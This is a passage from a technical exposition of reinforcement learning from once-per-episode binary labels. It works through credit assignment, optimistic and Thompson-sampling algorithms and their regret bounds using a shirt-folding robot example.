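The agent needs to know what it actually received, not just the average. In one of their examples, an action gives 4 units of one good or 4 of another, with equal chance. The next action adds 4 units of whichever good the agent chooses, and the utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that knows what it received always ends with a utility of 4. If a learned reward model outputs only the average, 2 of each, the agent has to guess and ends with 2 on average. It would then do better to start with a safe action that gives 3 of each, so losing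 the memory also changes the best choice at earlier steps. The robot would face the same problem if its features left out the crease, since its running score would be the same after either start.

### How much each step contributed

To compute a running score, the agent has to divide the total among the steps, and the labels only partly determine how. Take any set of weights under the direct map, add some number c to every weight for step 1, and subtract c from every weight for step 2. Every trajectory has exactly one step 1 and one step 2, so

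(w₁(s₁, a₁) + c) + (w₂(s₂, a₂) − c) = w₁(s₁, a₁) + w₂(s₂, a₂)

Every trajectory keeps the same score, so the probability of each label stays the same. Even unlimited data could not distinguish the two sets of weights. With ten steps, there are nine independent shifts of this kind.

The shifts don't affect which policy the agent chooses. The running score after step 1 is c higher in every episode, and step 2 subtracts that c, so both sets of weights lead to the same actions. The labels can therefore determine the best policy even if they don't determine how much each step contributed.

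If the cloth never slipped, even more of the division would be undetermined, because the shift could depend on the state. One could add any number to the weight of every action that leads to a given state, and subtract the same number from the weight of every action taken there at the next step. This is called *potential shaping*. For a robot with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it leaves 180 of the 800 dimensions of the weights undetermined, assuming that the robot can reach every state at steps 2 to 10. If any state can follow any action, only the nine constant shifts remain, because an action's weight cannot depend on which state comes next.

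*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves in general that the exact total rewards of all complete trajectories determine the per-step rewards only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to transitions that never occur. With unlimited logistic labels, an agent could work out these totals from each trajectory's success rate. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that expert demonstrations also leave potential shaping undetermined, even with a separate reward function for each step.

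The agent's estimate ŵ assigns a weight to every action, but these weights are partly a convention. By the fitting equation, the weights at each step add up to total successes minus total predicted successes, which is the same number for every step. So the fitted weights at step 1 always have the same sum as those at step 2, even if only the action at step 1 affects the outcome.

People can therefore go wrong if they read the weights as an explanation of the labels or reuse them in a different task. Suppose the fitted weights contain a shift with c = 3, and a designer later allows the robot to stop after step 1. Stopping early then keeps the extra 3 points, which multiplies the predicted odds of success by about 20 for no reason. Skalse and colleagues likewise find that most kinds of data determine rewards well enough to identify the best policy in the same environment, but not always in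 a new one.

Chatterji and colleagues give a faster algorithm, but they assume that for every direction in feature space, some policy has expected features that point at least a little way along it. The shift also prevents the direct map from satisfying this assumption, because the direction that adds at step 1 and subtracts at step 2 gives exactly 0 on every trajectory.

### Steps that always occur together

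Actions that the robot has always taken together are a more serious problem, because the missing information can keep it from finding the best policy. Suppose gripping the sleeve adds 3 points and smoothing the collar subtracts 1, but the robot has always done both or neither. The fit then splits the total of 2 points equally between the two actions. Because smoothing appears to help, the robot keeps doing both and succeeds 88% of the time, when gripping alone would succeed 95% of the time. If the environment makes it impossible to do one without the other, it doesn't matter how the points are divided.

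*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much variety the data need when recorded trajectories come with only a total reward. An ordinary least-squares fit finds per-step rewards whose sums match those totals. The individual rewards may be wrong, but the fit still estimates a policy's expected total accurately if the data contain each action the policy takes, in each state where it takes it, often enough. The error bound depends on how often the data contain these individual actions, not on how often they contain the policy's complete trajectories, which need not appear at all. For example, in a ten-step task with four actions, where the actions do not affect the states, random play takes the policy's action at any one step a quarter of the time but matches all ten actions only about once in a million episodes.

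This is consistent with the example of the grip and the collar, because Jia and colleagues assume that a Markov policy collected the data. Such a policy cannot take both actions in some episodes and neither in the rest unless the state at the later step shows what happened earlier. If the state does show this and the policy behaves that way, the data contain no example of leaving the collar alone after a grip, and the guarantee does not apply. Their theorem also concerns expected totals, so it supports the score objective more directly than the success objective.

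### Methods that divide the reward anyway

Many training methods turn one reward per episode into a reward for each step. The labels don't fully determine how to divide the reward, so these methods need another rule. *TrajEvolve* (2026) classifies each step of a long task as necessary or redundant instead of assigning exact amounts, on the grounds that learning mainly requires knowing whether a step helped. But a shift by c can make a positive weight negative, so even the sign of a weight does not show whether the step helped. Determining that requires comparing the step with an alternative.

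Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) make the comparison explicit in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* by estimating how the outcome would have changed if a baseline policy had chosen some of the actions instead. They then divide the difference using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every possible order of joining. The order matters because μ is curved. Suppose two tidy folds are worth 2 points each and the score would be 0 without them. The fold counted first raises the chance of success from 50% to 88%, and the second raises it only to 98%. The Shapley rule averages these gains, so each fold gets 24 percentage points.

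Li and colleagues prove that replacing the original rewards with these credits leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also test whether the credits separate skill from luck, using a problem where the first action leads either to a branch where the last action determines the outcome or to one where a coin flip does. Their method gives the last action no credit on the coin-flip branch and gives the first action more credit for a success on the skill branch. None of the other methods they tested got both right. However, the credits depend on the baseline policy, which the designer has to choose.

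A simpler rule sets a step's credit equal to the change in the expected chance of success. Ielanskyi and colleagues use it for segments of a language model's reasoning. They estimate the change from the probability the model assigns to a reference answer and solution before and after each segment. This kind of credit also depends on what the agent does later. In the folding example, a smooth start raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.88 if the robot always plays safe, but only from 0.57 to 0.88 if it follows the history-dependent policy. Crediting differences between successive predictions goes back at least to *RUDDER* (2018), which showed that redistributing an episode's reward this way does not change which policies are optimal.

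Jia and colleagues prove a related result for the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. Using any policy's advantages as per-step rewards still leads to the optimal policy. This works through potential shaping. On average, an advantage equals the original reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, and the values cancel over the episode. Using the full expected return from each action as the reward can lead to a worse policy, because the value of a good state then counts again at every step.

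Other methods fit per-step rewards directly to the episode's total. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) does this by training a reward function of the current state and action, and describes a simpler alternative that gives every step an equal share. A reward function of the current state and action suits the score objective, but under the success objective it can discard information the agent needs about earlier steps. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards has no reason to act differently after a smooth start than after a creased one, so in the folding example it would have no reason to do better than 0.50.

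The outcome carries some information about the individual steps when they largely determine it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that write out their reasoning while judging whether a solution is correct, and derives a lower bound on how many bits of information that reasoning must contain about which steps are right. The bound is the uncertainty of the outcome, minus the uncertainty due to the model's errors, minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew which steps were right. Suppose half the solutions are correct, the model judges 90% of them correctly, and the steps fully determine the outcome. The bound is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Specifying which steps are right in a ten-step solution can take ten bits, so the bound is far too low to guarantee that the reasoning locates each mistake.

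## An optimistic algorithm and its regret bound

Once the robot has fitted weights and an error bound, it still has to choose what to try next. If it always plays the policy that looks best so far, two early failures with a new collar fold could stop it from ever trying that fold again, even if the fold works nine times out of ten. Chatterji and colleagues avoid this with an optimistic agent, which plays the policy that would be best if its uncertain estimates turned out as well as the data allow. The algorithm adapts UCBVI, a method for per-step rewards that Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017.

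If the policy with the highest optimistic value is good, the agent loses little by playing it. If the policy is bad, its optimistic value is far too high, which can happen only where the agent is very uncertain. Playing the policy reduces that uncertainty, so a bad policy can't keep the highest optimistic value forever.

### The algorithm

In the first episode the agent acts at random. Before each later episode it does the following.

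1. It fits ŵ to all the labels so far.
2. It estimates the transition probabilities from counts. If gripping a corner in some state has made the cloth slip in 30 of 100 tries, the estimate is 0.3. For an action it has never tried in a state, it treats every next state as equally likely.
3. It gives every trajectory an inflated value, which is the predicted chance of success plus two kinds of bonus.
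4. It finds the policy with the highest expected inflated value under the estimated transitions. The search includes history-dependent policies, which can make it very expensive.
5. It plays that policy for one episode, then adds the trajectory and label to its records.

The agent must know in advance how the environment draws starting states, the bound B on the length of w, and the number of episodes N, which appears in both bonuses.

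### The two bonuses

The *score bonus* covers uncertainty about w. It is the confidence bound from the logistic fit, √κ · β · u(τ), where u(τ) is short for the Σ⁻¹ norm of φ(τ), the measure of how unfamiliar the trajectory is. The *transition bonus* ξ(s, a) covers uncertainty about what happens after action a in state s. The inflated value of a trajectory is

G(τ) = min{ μ(ŵ·φ(τ)) + √κ · β · u(τ), 1 } + ξ(s₁, a₁) + … + ξ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})

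The minimum keeps the optimistic chance of success from exceeding 1. The last action gets no transition bonus because no state follows it. If the agent has taken action a in state s a total of n times, then

ξ(s, a) = min{ 2, 4√(L/n) }, with L = ln( 6 · (SAH)^H · (8NH²)^S · ln n / δ )

and ξ = 2 if n = 0. Here δ is the failure probability that the designer accepts for the whole guarantee, divided by 6N.

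The bonus starts at 2, which is larger than any possible chance of success, and falls only after many visits. For a small robot with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, running for a million episodes with 95% confidence, L is about 171. The bonus for a state and action then stays at 2 until the robot has tried that pair about 680 times. The nine bonuses in an episode add up to less than 1 only after about 222,000 visits to each pair.

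### Why the transition bonus covers every history

Most of L comes from two factors, (SAH)^H and (8NH²)^S. Both come from comparing a policy's chance of success under the real transitions with its chance under the estimated ones. The proof switches between the two one step at a time, using episodes whose first h steps follow the estimated transitions and whose remaining steps follow the real ones. Increasing h by one changes how a single next state is drawn, so the total error is a sum of H − 1 one-step errors.

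Each one-step error depends on the value of every possible next state. That value doesn't depend on how the agent got there when rewards are given at each step, but it can when there is only a single label at the end. In the folding example, the state after the robot hides the sleeve is worth 0.88 after a smooth start and 0.26 after a creased one, if the robot acts well from there. Each partial history therefore has its own set of next-state values, and the estimated transitions have to give nearly the right average for every set.

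The small robot has 10 pairs of state and action, so there are 10⁹ possible histories of nine steps. The proof handles them with a *union bound*, which states that the probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. If each estimate's failure probability is a billion times smaller than the total allowed, all the estimates hold together with the required probability. The width of such an interval grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 1/(failure probability), and a billion histories add only ln 10⁹ = 20.7 to L. In general, the histories add a term proportional to H, up to logarithms, although their number is exponential in H.

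The agent does not need separate data for each history either. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent can pool its visits to each state-action pair across all histories.

The factor with S in the exponent arises because the agent uses the same data to estimate the transitions and to pick a policy that looks good under those estimates. The resulting values of the next states may be the ones for which the estimates are wrong, so the proof has to cover every set of values that could come up. It rounds the value of each state to a grid with about 8NH² levels, which leaves (8NH²)^S possible sets, and takes a union bound over those too. This adds S ln(8NH²) to L. For the small robot that is about 102, compared with 46 from the histories as the paper counts them. The width of the transition bonus therefore grows as √(H + S), up to logarithms.

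### The proof in four steps

**The agent is optimistic.** Let V\* be the best policy's chance of success and Ṽ_t the expected inflated value of the policy the agent plays in episode t. With high probability, the transition bonuses make up for errors in the estimated transitions, and the score bonus for errors in ŵ. The best policy's inflated values therefore sum to at least V\* times the number of episodes. The agent picks the policy with the highest inflated value in each episode, so the sum of the Ṽ_t is at least as large.

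**Regret is at most the total inflation.** It follows that

R(N) ≤ (Ṽ₁ − V₁) + (Ṽ₂ − V₂) + … + (Ṽ_N − V_N)

where V_t is the real chance of success of the policy played. The unknown V\* has dropped out. Everything on the right concerns policies that the agent actually plays, and so collects data on. The proof splits each difference into inflation from the score and inflation from the transitions.

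**The score bonuses add up slowly.** In each episode, the predicted chance of success may be too high by the width of the confidence bound, and the bonus adds the same width again. The inflation is therefore at most 2√κ · β · u(τ_t), apart from random fluctuations, which add a term of order √N. The *determinant lemma* then shows that the agent can't keep meeting unfamiliar trajectories.

The determinant of the design matrix Σ measures how much data the agent has across all directions in feature space. Adding a trajectory to Σ multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + u(τ_t)². An unfamiliar trajectory therefore increases it a lot. But features have length at most 1, so after N episodes the determinant is at most (1 + N/(κd))^d times its starting value. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that x ≤ 2 ln(1 + x) for x between 0 and 1, gives

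u(τ₁)² + … + u(τ_N)² ≤ 2d ln(1 + N/(κd))

With d = 100, κ = 4 and a million episodes, the sum of the squared u(τ_t) is at most about 1,565, although a single unfamiliar trajectory can contribute 0.25. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the u(τ_t) is at most the square root of the product of N and this bound. The total inflation from the score is therefore of order √(κd) · β · √N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

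**The transition bonuses also shrink with repeated visits.** The bonus on the n-th visit to a state and action is about 4√(L/n). Since 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n, the bonuses from ten thousand visits to one pair add up to less than 800√L. The total over all pairs is largest when the agent divides its visits equally among them, in which case it grows as √(SA) times the square root of the total number of visits.

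The proof multiplies these bonuses by 2H + 1. Their sum over an episode can approach 2H, so the inflated values can be much larger than 1, and an error in the transition estimates has a correspondingly larger effect.

### The bound

With probability as close to 1 as the designer chose, the regret is at most

Õ( [ H√((H+S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^{3/2}) ] √N + (H+S)HSA )

The symbol Õ leaves out constant factors and logarithms. For the small robot, the direct feature map has d = SAH = 100 entries. The table gives the size of each term that multiplies √N when κ is 4, its lowest possible value.

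| Term | Where it comes from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| H√((H+S)SA) | Transition bonuses: H from the range of the inflated values, √(H+S) from the union bounds, √(SA) from the number of pairs to learn about | 122 |
| H² | Chance differences between the bonuses that the agent expects to collect and those it does collect | 100 |
| √(κd) · d³ | Score bonuses: √κ from the flattest part of the logistic curve, √d from the determinant lemma, d³ from β | 20,000,000 |
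| √(κd) · B^{3/2} | The part of β that allows for large weights | 0 |

The first term in the published bound seems too small by a factor of √H. The proof uses N as the total number of visits to state-action pairs, but N episodes of H steps contain about NH visits. Correcting this raises the 122 to 387. The regret still grows as √N, and the first term is still tiny compared with the term from the score bonuses.

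β, which sets the width of the confidence bound, grows roughly as d³, and the determinant lemma contributes another factor of √d. With direct features, the regret can therefore grow as the number of states, actions or steps to the power 3.5. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this term by about 11, even if κ stays the same.

For comparison, Chatterji and colleagues cite √(HSAN) as the best possible rate when the agent sees a reward after every step, which is 10√N for the small robot. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives the rate as √(HSAT). In the result by Azar and co-authors, T counts steps, and each step can earn a reward of up to 1. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, as it is with a yes-or-no label, the equivalent rate is √(SAN), or about 3√N for the robot. The bound for labels is more than a million times larger than either 10√N or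 3√N.

### What the numbers mean

An agent can lose at most 1 per episode, so its regret over N episodes never exceeds N, even if it learns nothing. The bound improves on this only when 20,000,000√N is less than N, which requires more than 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes, or about 13 million years at one episode per second. Even this calculation favors the bound. It uses κ = 4, which requires B = 0, and in that case every label is a coin flip and there is nothing to learn. It also leaves out constants and logarithms, which raise the threshold to about 10²⁸ episodes.

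The β that makes the bound loose also controls what the agent does, so it can slow learning even if the proof overstates the regret. Under the rescaled direct map, every trajectory has features of length 1, so u(τ) is at least 1/√(κ + t) after t episodes. For the small robot, the score bonus then stays above 1 throughout any run of up to about 10²² episodes, and the cap sets every trajectory's optimistic chance of success to exactly 1. The robot would choose policies by their transition bonuses alone, and the labels would not affect its behaviour. Using the algorithm in practice would require shrinking the score bonus by a large factor and giving up the guarantee as proved.

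For this robot, the bound is even worse than that of a crude alternative that makes no assumption about labels and treats every possible history as a separate state. The agent then faces an ordinary problem with a reward at the last step and about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ history-action pairs. By the per-step rate that Chatterji and colleagues cite, its regret would grow as about 330,000√N, which is about 60 times smaller than 20,000,000√N.

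But the crude method's rate grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 20 steps instead of 10, it becomes about 5 × 10¹⁰ √N, while the term from the score bonuses rises only to about 2 × 10⁸ √N if κ remains 4. The theorem gives the better rate from 15 steps onwards. It is a poor guide to how many episodes a real robot would need, but it is useful because it shows that the regret can grow as √N, with a factor polynomial in S, A, H, d and κ, even though the best policy may depend on the whole history and the agent gets only one bit per episode.

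### Tighter bounds

Russac and colleagues use a stronger penalty on large weights, which makes β grow only as √d, up to logarithms, and removes much of the d³. The same proof then gives a score term of about √κ · d · (1+B)^{3/2} · √N. For the small robot, with κ = 4 and B = 0, this reduces the factor multiplying √N from 20,000,000 to 200. With all constants and logarithms included, the score term would fall below N after about 1.5 billion episodes instead of 10²⁸. That is still a large number, but most of the original figure came from tuning rather than from the problem itself.

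Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, achieve a similar improvement in a different way, by adapting an algorithm for pairwise preferences to once-per-episode labels. The objective is again the probability of a 1. In place of d³, their bound contains two measures of how complicated the labelling rule could be. The first is the *eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which each could still surprise an agent that had seen the earlier ones. The second is the logarithm of the number of rules needed to approximate every possible rule closely.

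For logistic labels, the eluder dimension is at most about κ²d and the logarithm is about d. The score term is the square root of the product of these two quantities and N, or κd√N. This grows faster with κ than √κ · d^{3.5} · √N does, but much more slowly with d, so it is smaller unless κ exceeds roughly d⁵, which is 10¹⁰ for the small robot.

The improvement does not extend to the transition term, which also depends on the complexity of the possible transition rules. If the agent knows nothing about these rules in advance, it has about S²A probabilities to learn, and the term grows as S²A√(HN). With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about 5,100√N, compared with about 1,600√N for Chatterji and colleagues' first term after the √H correction. Chen and colleagues note that their algorithm is computationally inefficient, so it does not make the search for the optimistic policy any easier.

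They also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a problem with d trajectory features on which the regret grows at least as fast as d√N. In that problem the chance of success is linear in the features, so the logistic curve is not involved. A linear dependence on d is therefore the best possible in general, and both the retuned bound and theirs achieve it.

The dependence on κ is less settled. For bandits, where an episode is a single choice, Russac and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm by Faury and co-authors whose regret grows as d√N + κ, so κ is added once instead of multiplying √N. Du and colleagues and Liu and colleagues give newer upper and lower bounds for binary labels in full episodes, and the lower bound of Liu and colleagues is also linear in d. But both papers measure regret by the expected score, so their results do not directly tighten a bound on lost successes.

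## Computing the optimistic policy

The regret bound assumes that, before every episode, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected inflated value. Chatterji and colleagues warn that this search might be difficult, but they don't prove that every method must be slow.

The obvious method is to work backwards. The agent finds the best last action for every possible history of the episode so far, then the best action one step earlier, and so on. A robot with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ possible histories before the last action, and each extra step multiplies that number by 80.

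Adding the running score to the state avoids this when the value of a trajectory depends only on its total score. But the inflated value also contains the score bonus √κ · β · u(τ), and u(τ) is not a sum over steps. Even if a trajectory's features are the sum of per-step features φ₁, …, φ_H, u(τ)² contains a term φ_gᵀΣ⁻¹φ_h for every pair of steps g and h. An action's effect on the bonus therefore depends on the earlier actions.

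Suppose the robot has gripped the sleeve and smoothed the collar 10,000 times, always together. Let κ = 4, and let each of the two actions contribute a feature of size 1/√2. Then u(τ) is 0.25 if the robot only grips the sleeve, but 0.01 if it also smooths the collar. To plan its last action, the robot would therefore have to remember the features it has collected so far, and with the direct map those features record the whole history.

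The norm makes the optimistic policy hard to compute even when history-dependent policies aren't needed. With sum feedback, a Markov policy is always good enough, but the optimistic algorithm of Efroni and colleagues still has to maximise a convex function before each episode, which is computationally hard in general. A convex function is easy to minimise because any local minimum is also a global one, but it can have a separate local maximum at each corner of the region being searched. Here the corners correspond to deterministic policies, and the robot with 20 states can have as many as 4²⁰⁰ of them.

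### Splitting the bonus between steps

Chatterji and colleagues give a second algorithm that replaces u(τ) with the sum of the Σ⁻¹ norms of the per-step features. This sum is never smaller than u(τ), by the triangle inequality, so the agent remains optimistic, but it can become far too optimistic. In the example, the grip and the smoothing each have a norm of 0.25. The sum for doing both is therefore 0.50, whereas u(τ) is only 0.01 because the robot has already done both together 10,000 times.

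The sum is at most √(H · λ_max/λ_min) times u(τ), where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the design matrix Σ. These measure how much data the agent has in the best-covered and worst-covered directions of feature space, so the agent can limit the excess by collecting data in poorly covered directions. If the robot had done only the first action in 350 of its 10,000 episodes and only the second in another 350, the sum would be about 7 times u(τ) instead of 50 times.

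The algorithm needs three assumptions beyond the logistic model:

- The features add over steps, φ(τ) = φ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + φ_H(s_H, a_H).
- Features from different steps are orthogonal, so φ_g(s, a) · φ_h(s′, a′) = 0 whenever g ≠ h. This excludes the shorter map that counts how often the robot took each action regardless of the step.
- There is a known number ω between 0 and 1 such that, for every direction v of length 1, some policy has an expected value of v·φ(τ) of at least ω. This is called *explorability*.

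Suppose only the firmness of the robot's grip, firm or light, matters at each of ten steps. Each step has its own feature, which is 1/√10 for a firm grip and −1/√10 for a light one. For any v, the robot can grip firmly at the steps where v is positive and lightly where it is negative. This always gives at least 1/√10, so ω can be 0.316.

The direct map fails the third assumption, as the example of shifting points from one step to another showed. It also fails because its entries are never negative, so no policy can move in the negative direction along any of them. Allowing either v or −v would fix the sign problem, since the proof uses only the square of v·φ(τ). A designer would still have to remove the directions that correspond to shifts from the features first.

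### Learning to explore every direction

Before optimising for success, the agent builds a collection of policies that together cover the whole feature space. It starts with the d × d matrix A = (ω²/16)I and repeats the following steps.

1. It finds the direction v that A covers least. In the first round, v is arbitrary.
2. It ignores the labels and gives itself a reward of v·φ_h(s, a) at each step. It then runs EULER, an algorithm for per-step rewards that Zanette and Brunskill published in 2019, and keeps the policies that EULER produces.
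3. It plays a random mixture of these policies for a further batch of episodes and computes the average features, â.
4. It adds ââᵀ to A, and stops once the smallest eigenvalue of A is at least ω²/8.

The result is an *exploration mixture*, which picks one of the rounds at random and plays a policy from it. Each round multiplies the determinant of A by more than 1.5, but the limit on feature length keeps the determinant from growing that fast for long, so the loop ends after at most d ln(1 + 16N/(dω²))/ln 1.5 rounds. Under the mixture, the average squared feature in every direction is at least of order ω²/d, up to logarithms.

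This preparation can take a long time. Each round needs about S²AH²/ω² episodes for EULER and d³/ω⁴ for the averages, leaving out constants and logarithms. The gripping robot, with 5 states, 2 actions and a billion episodes to play, would need 150,000 episodes per round for up to 580 rounds, or about 87 million episodes in total. Gripping at random would cover every direction of this feature space without any preparation. The preparation is worthwhile when some features appear only after a long run of the right actions.

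### Why the regret grows faster

After the preparation, the agent plays the exploration mixture in episode t with probability t^(−1/3), and otherwise plays the policy that is best under the new bonus. Over a million episodes it explores about 15,000 times, and by the end it does so in one episode out of a hundred.

The exponent 1/3 balances two costs. Suppose the agent explored with probability t^(−a) instead.

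- Exploring costs at most 1 per episode, so the total is of order N^(1−a).
- The worst-covered direction receives data at a rate of t^(−a), so the ratio λ_max/λ_min can grow as t^a. The new bonus can then exceed the old one by a factor that grows as t^(a/2). The old bonuses add up to order √N, so the new ones add up to order N^(1/2 + a/2).

More exploration raises the first cost and lowers the second. They grow equally fast when 1 − a = 1/2 + a/2, which gives a = 1/3 and a regret of order N^(2/3). The main term in the bound is

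Õ( (√(κH) · d/ω) · (d³ + B^{3/2}) · N^(2/3) )

The average shortfall per episode now shrinks as N^(−1/3) instead of N^(−1/2). The agent needs eight times as many episodes to halve the guaranteed shortfall, compared with four times under the original algorithm.

### Planning on a grid

With the new bonus, the agent can plan using the current state and three running sums, which are the fitted score, the score bonus and the transition bonus collected so far. Chatterji and colleagues round each sum to a grid with

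m = ⌈12H²ζ/ε⌉

cells. Here ζ is a limit on the size of each sum, and ε is how far the resulting policy may fall short of the best one. The symbols ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

The agent starts with the last step. For each state and each combination of three cells, it computes the final inflated value of every action and stores the best action with its value. It then works backward one step at a time. Each action leads to new sums, which the agent rounds to the grid, and to a next state drawn from the estimated transitions. The agent averages the values it has already stored for the possible next states and again stores the best action with its value. During the episode, the agent tracks its three sums and looks up the stored action.

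The table has S · m³ entries per step. This size is polynomial in S, H, ζ and 1/ε, whereas the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. But with H = 10, ζ = 5 and ε = 0.1, m is 60,000 and m³ is about 2 × 10¹⁴. At eight bytes per entry, the values for one state at one step would take up about 1.7 petabytes, and the agent would have to recompute them before every episode.

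These settings are also lenient. An error of ε per episode can add as much as εN to the regret, so ε has to shrink as N^(−1/3) to preserve the N^(2/3) rate. A value of 0.1 is small enough for a thousand episodes, but for a million it has to be 0.01, which makes the table a thousand times larger. The limit of ζ = 5 is too low early on, when the nine transition bonuses can add up to 18.

The dynamic program is impractical as published, but much of this computation can be avoided. The transition bonuses are added to the final value, so those already collected do not affect which action is best next. The agent can treat them as ordinary per-step rewards and drop the third sum. It can also stop counting the score bonus once it reaches 1, because the optimistic chance of success is then at its cap. Finally, the grid is finer than necessary. Rounding moves each sum by at most half a cell per step,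 so the total error grows in proportion to H. Cells of width 0.008 are enough for ε = 0.1 if the robot rounds its sums in the same way while acting. With fitted scores between −5 and 5, this leaves 1,250 cells for the score and 125 for its bonus, or about 156,000 entries per state and step. An ordinary computer can handle a table of that size.

### Sampling weights instead of adding a bonus

Du and colleagues replace the bonus on w with *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a plausible set of weights at random and acting as if they were correct. Their algorithm, SegBiTS, works for any number of segments per episode, including one. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, it does the following before each episode.

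1. It fits ŵ to the past labels by regularised logistic regression, with one weight for each combination of state and action.
2. It draws a random vector ξ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance κν²Σ⁻¹, where ν is a confidence width similar to β.
3. It adds the two to get w̃ = ŵ + ξ.
4. It finds the policy with the highest expected score under w̃, and plays it.

The last part of the computation is easy because w̃ is a list of per-step rewards, so the agent can find the best Markov policy by *value iteration*, the standard method of working backwards from the end of the episode. For 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the agent evaluates 800 combinations, each with an average over 20 next states, which takes about 16,000 multiplications.

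The noise replaces the bonus. Its covariance contains Σ⁻¹, so it is large in directions where the agent has little data. After 10,000 episodes of gripping and smoothing together, with κ = 4, the noise in the difference between the two weights is about 50 times as large as the noise in their sum. In some episodes the sampled weight for smoothing will be very low, so the robot will grip the sleeve without smoothing the collar, a combination it has not yet tried. The uncertainty still involves pairs of steps, but the agent accounts for them when it draws the sample and does not have to consider them when it plans.

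An agent that samples is optimistic in only some episodes. Du and colleagues prove that, as long as the confidence bound holds, the sampled score of the best policy exceeds its true score with probability at least 1/(2√(2πe)), or about 12%. This is because the error in the estimate is at most one standard deviation of the noise, and a Gaussian variable is often more than one standard deviation above its mean. Being optimistic in about one episode in eight is enough for regret of order √N. The argument comes from Efroni and colleagues, who used Thompson sampling to avoid their own convex maximisation problem. However, the constant in front of √N can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

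For unknown transitions, Du and colleagues give a version called SegBiTS-Tran. It estimates the transition probabilities from counts and adds a transition bonus to the sampled weight of each state-action pair. The bonus is a separate number for each pair, so value iteration still works. The agent is optimistic about the transitions and samples only the weights. Efroni and colleagues had also used this combination. Learning the transitions adds another term of order √N to the regret.

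Du and colleagues ran both versions of SegBiTS on a problem with 9 states, 5 actions and 100 steps for 30,000 episodes, and repeated each run 20 times. Their algorithms for sum feedback use an optimistic bonus based on a norm, which they describe as computationally inefficient, so for those they reduced the problem to 3 states and ran 1,000 episodes.

### A different kind of regret

SegBiTS seems to need less computation for planning than the second algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues, and its regret grows as √N rather than N^(2/3). The two regrets are not directly comparable, however, because SegBiTS counts lost score where the other algorithm counts lost successes, and a small regret of one kind does not imply a small regret of the other.

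In the first example of the safe and the risky fold, every policy has the same expected score, so SegBiTS has no regret in score whatever it does. But if it always chooses the safe fold, it has about 70,000 fewer successes over a million episodes than the policy that succeeds most often, and the gap grows in proportion to N. In the version where the risky fold lowers the score on average, the policy that succeeds most often has no regret in successes, but its regret in score grows in proportion to N.

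SegBiTS needs much less computation for planning, and it loses little performance when all the scores lie where the logistic curve is nearly straight. If the scores spread over the curved part, tracking the running sums may be worth the extra computation for a robot that needs to fold as many shirts as possible.

One could also try to combine the two approaches by sampling w̃ and then planning for success with a single running score. The table would be small, but the proof for SegBiTS does not directly apply. Under the score objective, a policy's sampled value is its expected features multiplied by w̃. This product is a single Gaussian number, so it is easy to calculate how often it is optimistic. Under the success objective, the value is an average of μ over many trajectories. The same noise can raise the scores of some trajectories and lower others, so a proof would have to show that the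 average is still optimistic often enough.

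## Long episodes and labels that stop informing

The bound for SegBiTS can grow exponentially with the length of the episode because the logistic curve is almost flat at high and low scores. If every step has a hidden reward between −r_max and r_max, the score of an H-step episode lies between −H·r_max and H·r_max. With r_max = 1, a robot that does everything right scores 10 in a ten-step episode and 20 in a twenty-step episode.

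When scores are very high, almost every label is 1, so the labels barely distinguish a good episode from a slightly better one. This is called *saturation*, and it also happens at very low scores, where almost every label is 0. At a score of 10, the robot fails 4.5 times in 100,000 attempts. If it wastes one step and scores 9, it fails 12.3 times in 100,000. It would have to make each kind of attempt about 111,000 times before the difference in failure rates reached twice its standard error. For scores of 20 and 19, it would need 2.4 billion attempts of each kind.

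Labelling mistakes make saturation worse. At a score of 10, the robot needs about 22,000 labels to estimate the log-odds with a standard error of 1. If the inspector mislabels 1% of shirts at random, the mistakes far outnumber the real failures, and the robot needs about 5 million labels, even if it knows how often the inspector is wrong.

### An exponential lower bound

Du and colleagues set out to prove that an agent with the score objective cannot avoid this cost. They cut each episode into m equal segments, and the probability that a segment's label is 1 is μ applied to the sum of its rewards. Their theorem says that for any constant c₀ between 0 and ½ there are environments where, after enough episodes, the regret of any algorithm is at least of order

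exp((½ − c₀) · H·r_max/m) · √(SAmN)

In their example, each episode starts in one of n equally likely states. Each starting state has one right action, which earns r_max and leads to a good state where every later step also earns r_max. Any other action earns slightly less, (1 − ε)r_max, and leads to a bad state where every later step earns that smaller amount. The first action therefore determines the reward at every step, and even a wrong one leads to a high score.

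Let x = H·r_max/m be the score of a segment after the right action, and x − Δ its score after a wrong one. The proof measures how well a label separates these two cases using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average evidence that one label gives for one explanation over another. An agent cannot reliably tell the two cases apart until its evidence adds up to about 1. Here the KL divergence is at most

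(μ(x) − μ(x − Δ))² / μ′(x)

The numerator is the squared difference between the two chances of a 1, and the denominator is the variance of the label after the right action. When Δ is small, the difference is about μ′(x)Δ, so the evidence per label is about μ′(x)Δ², which is tiny where the curve is flat.

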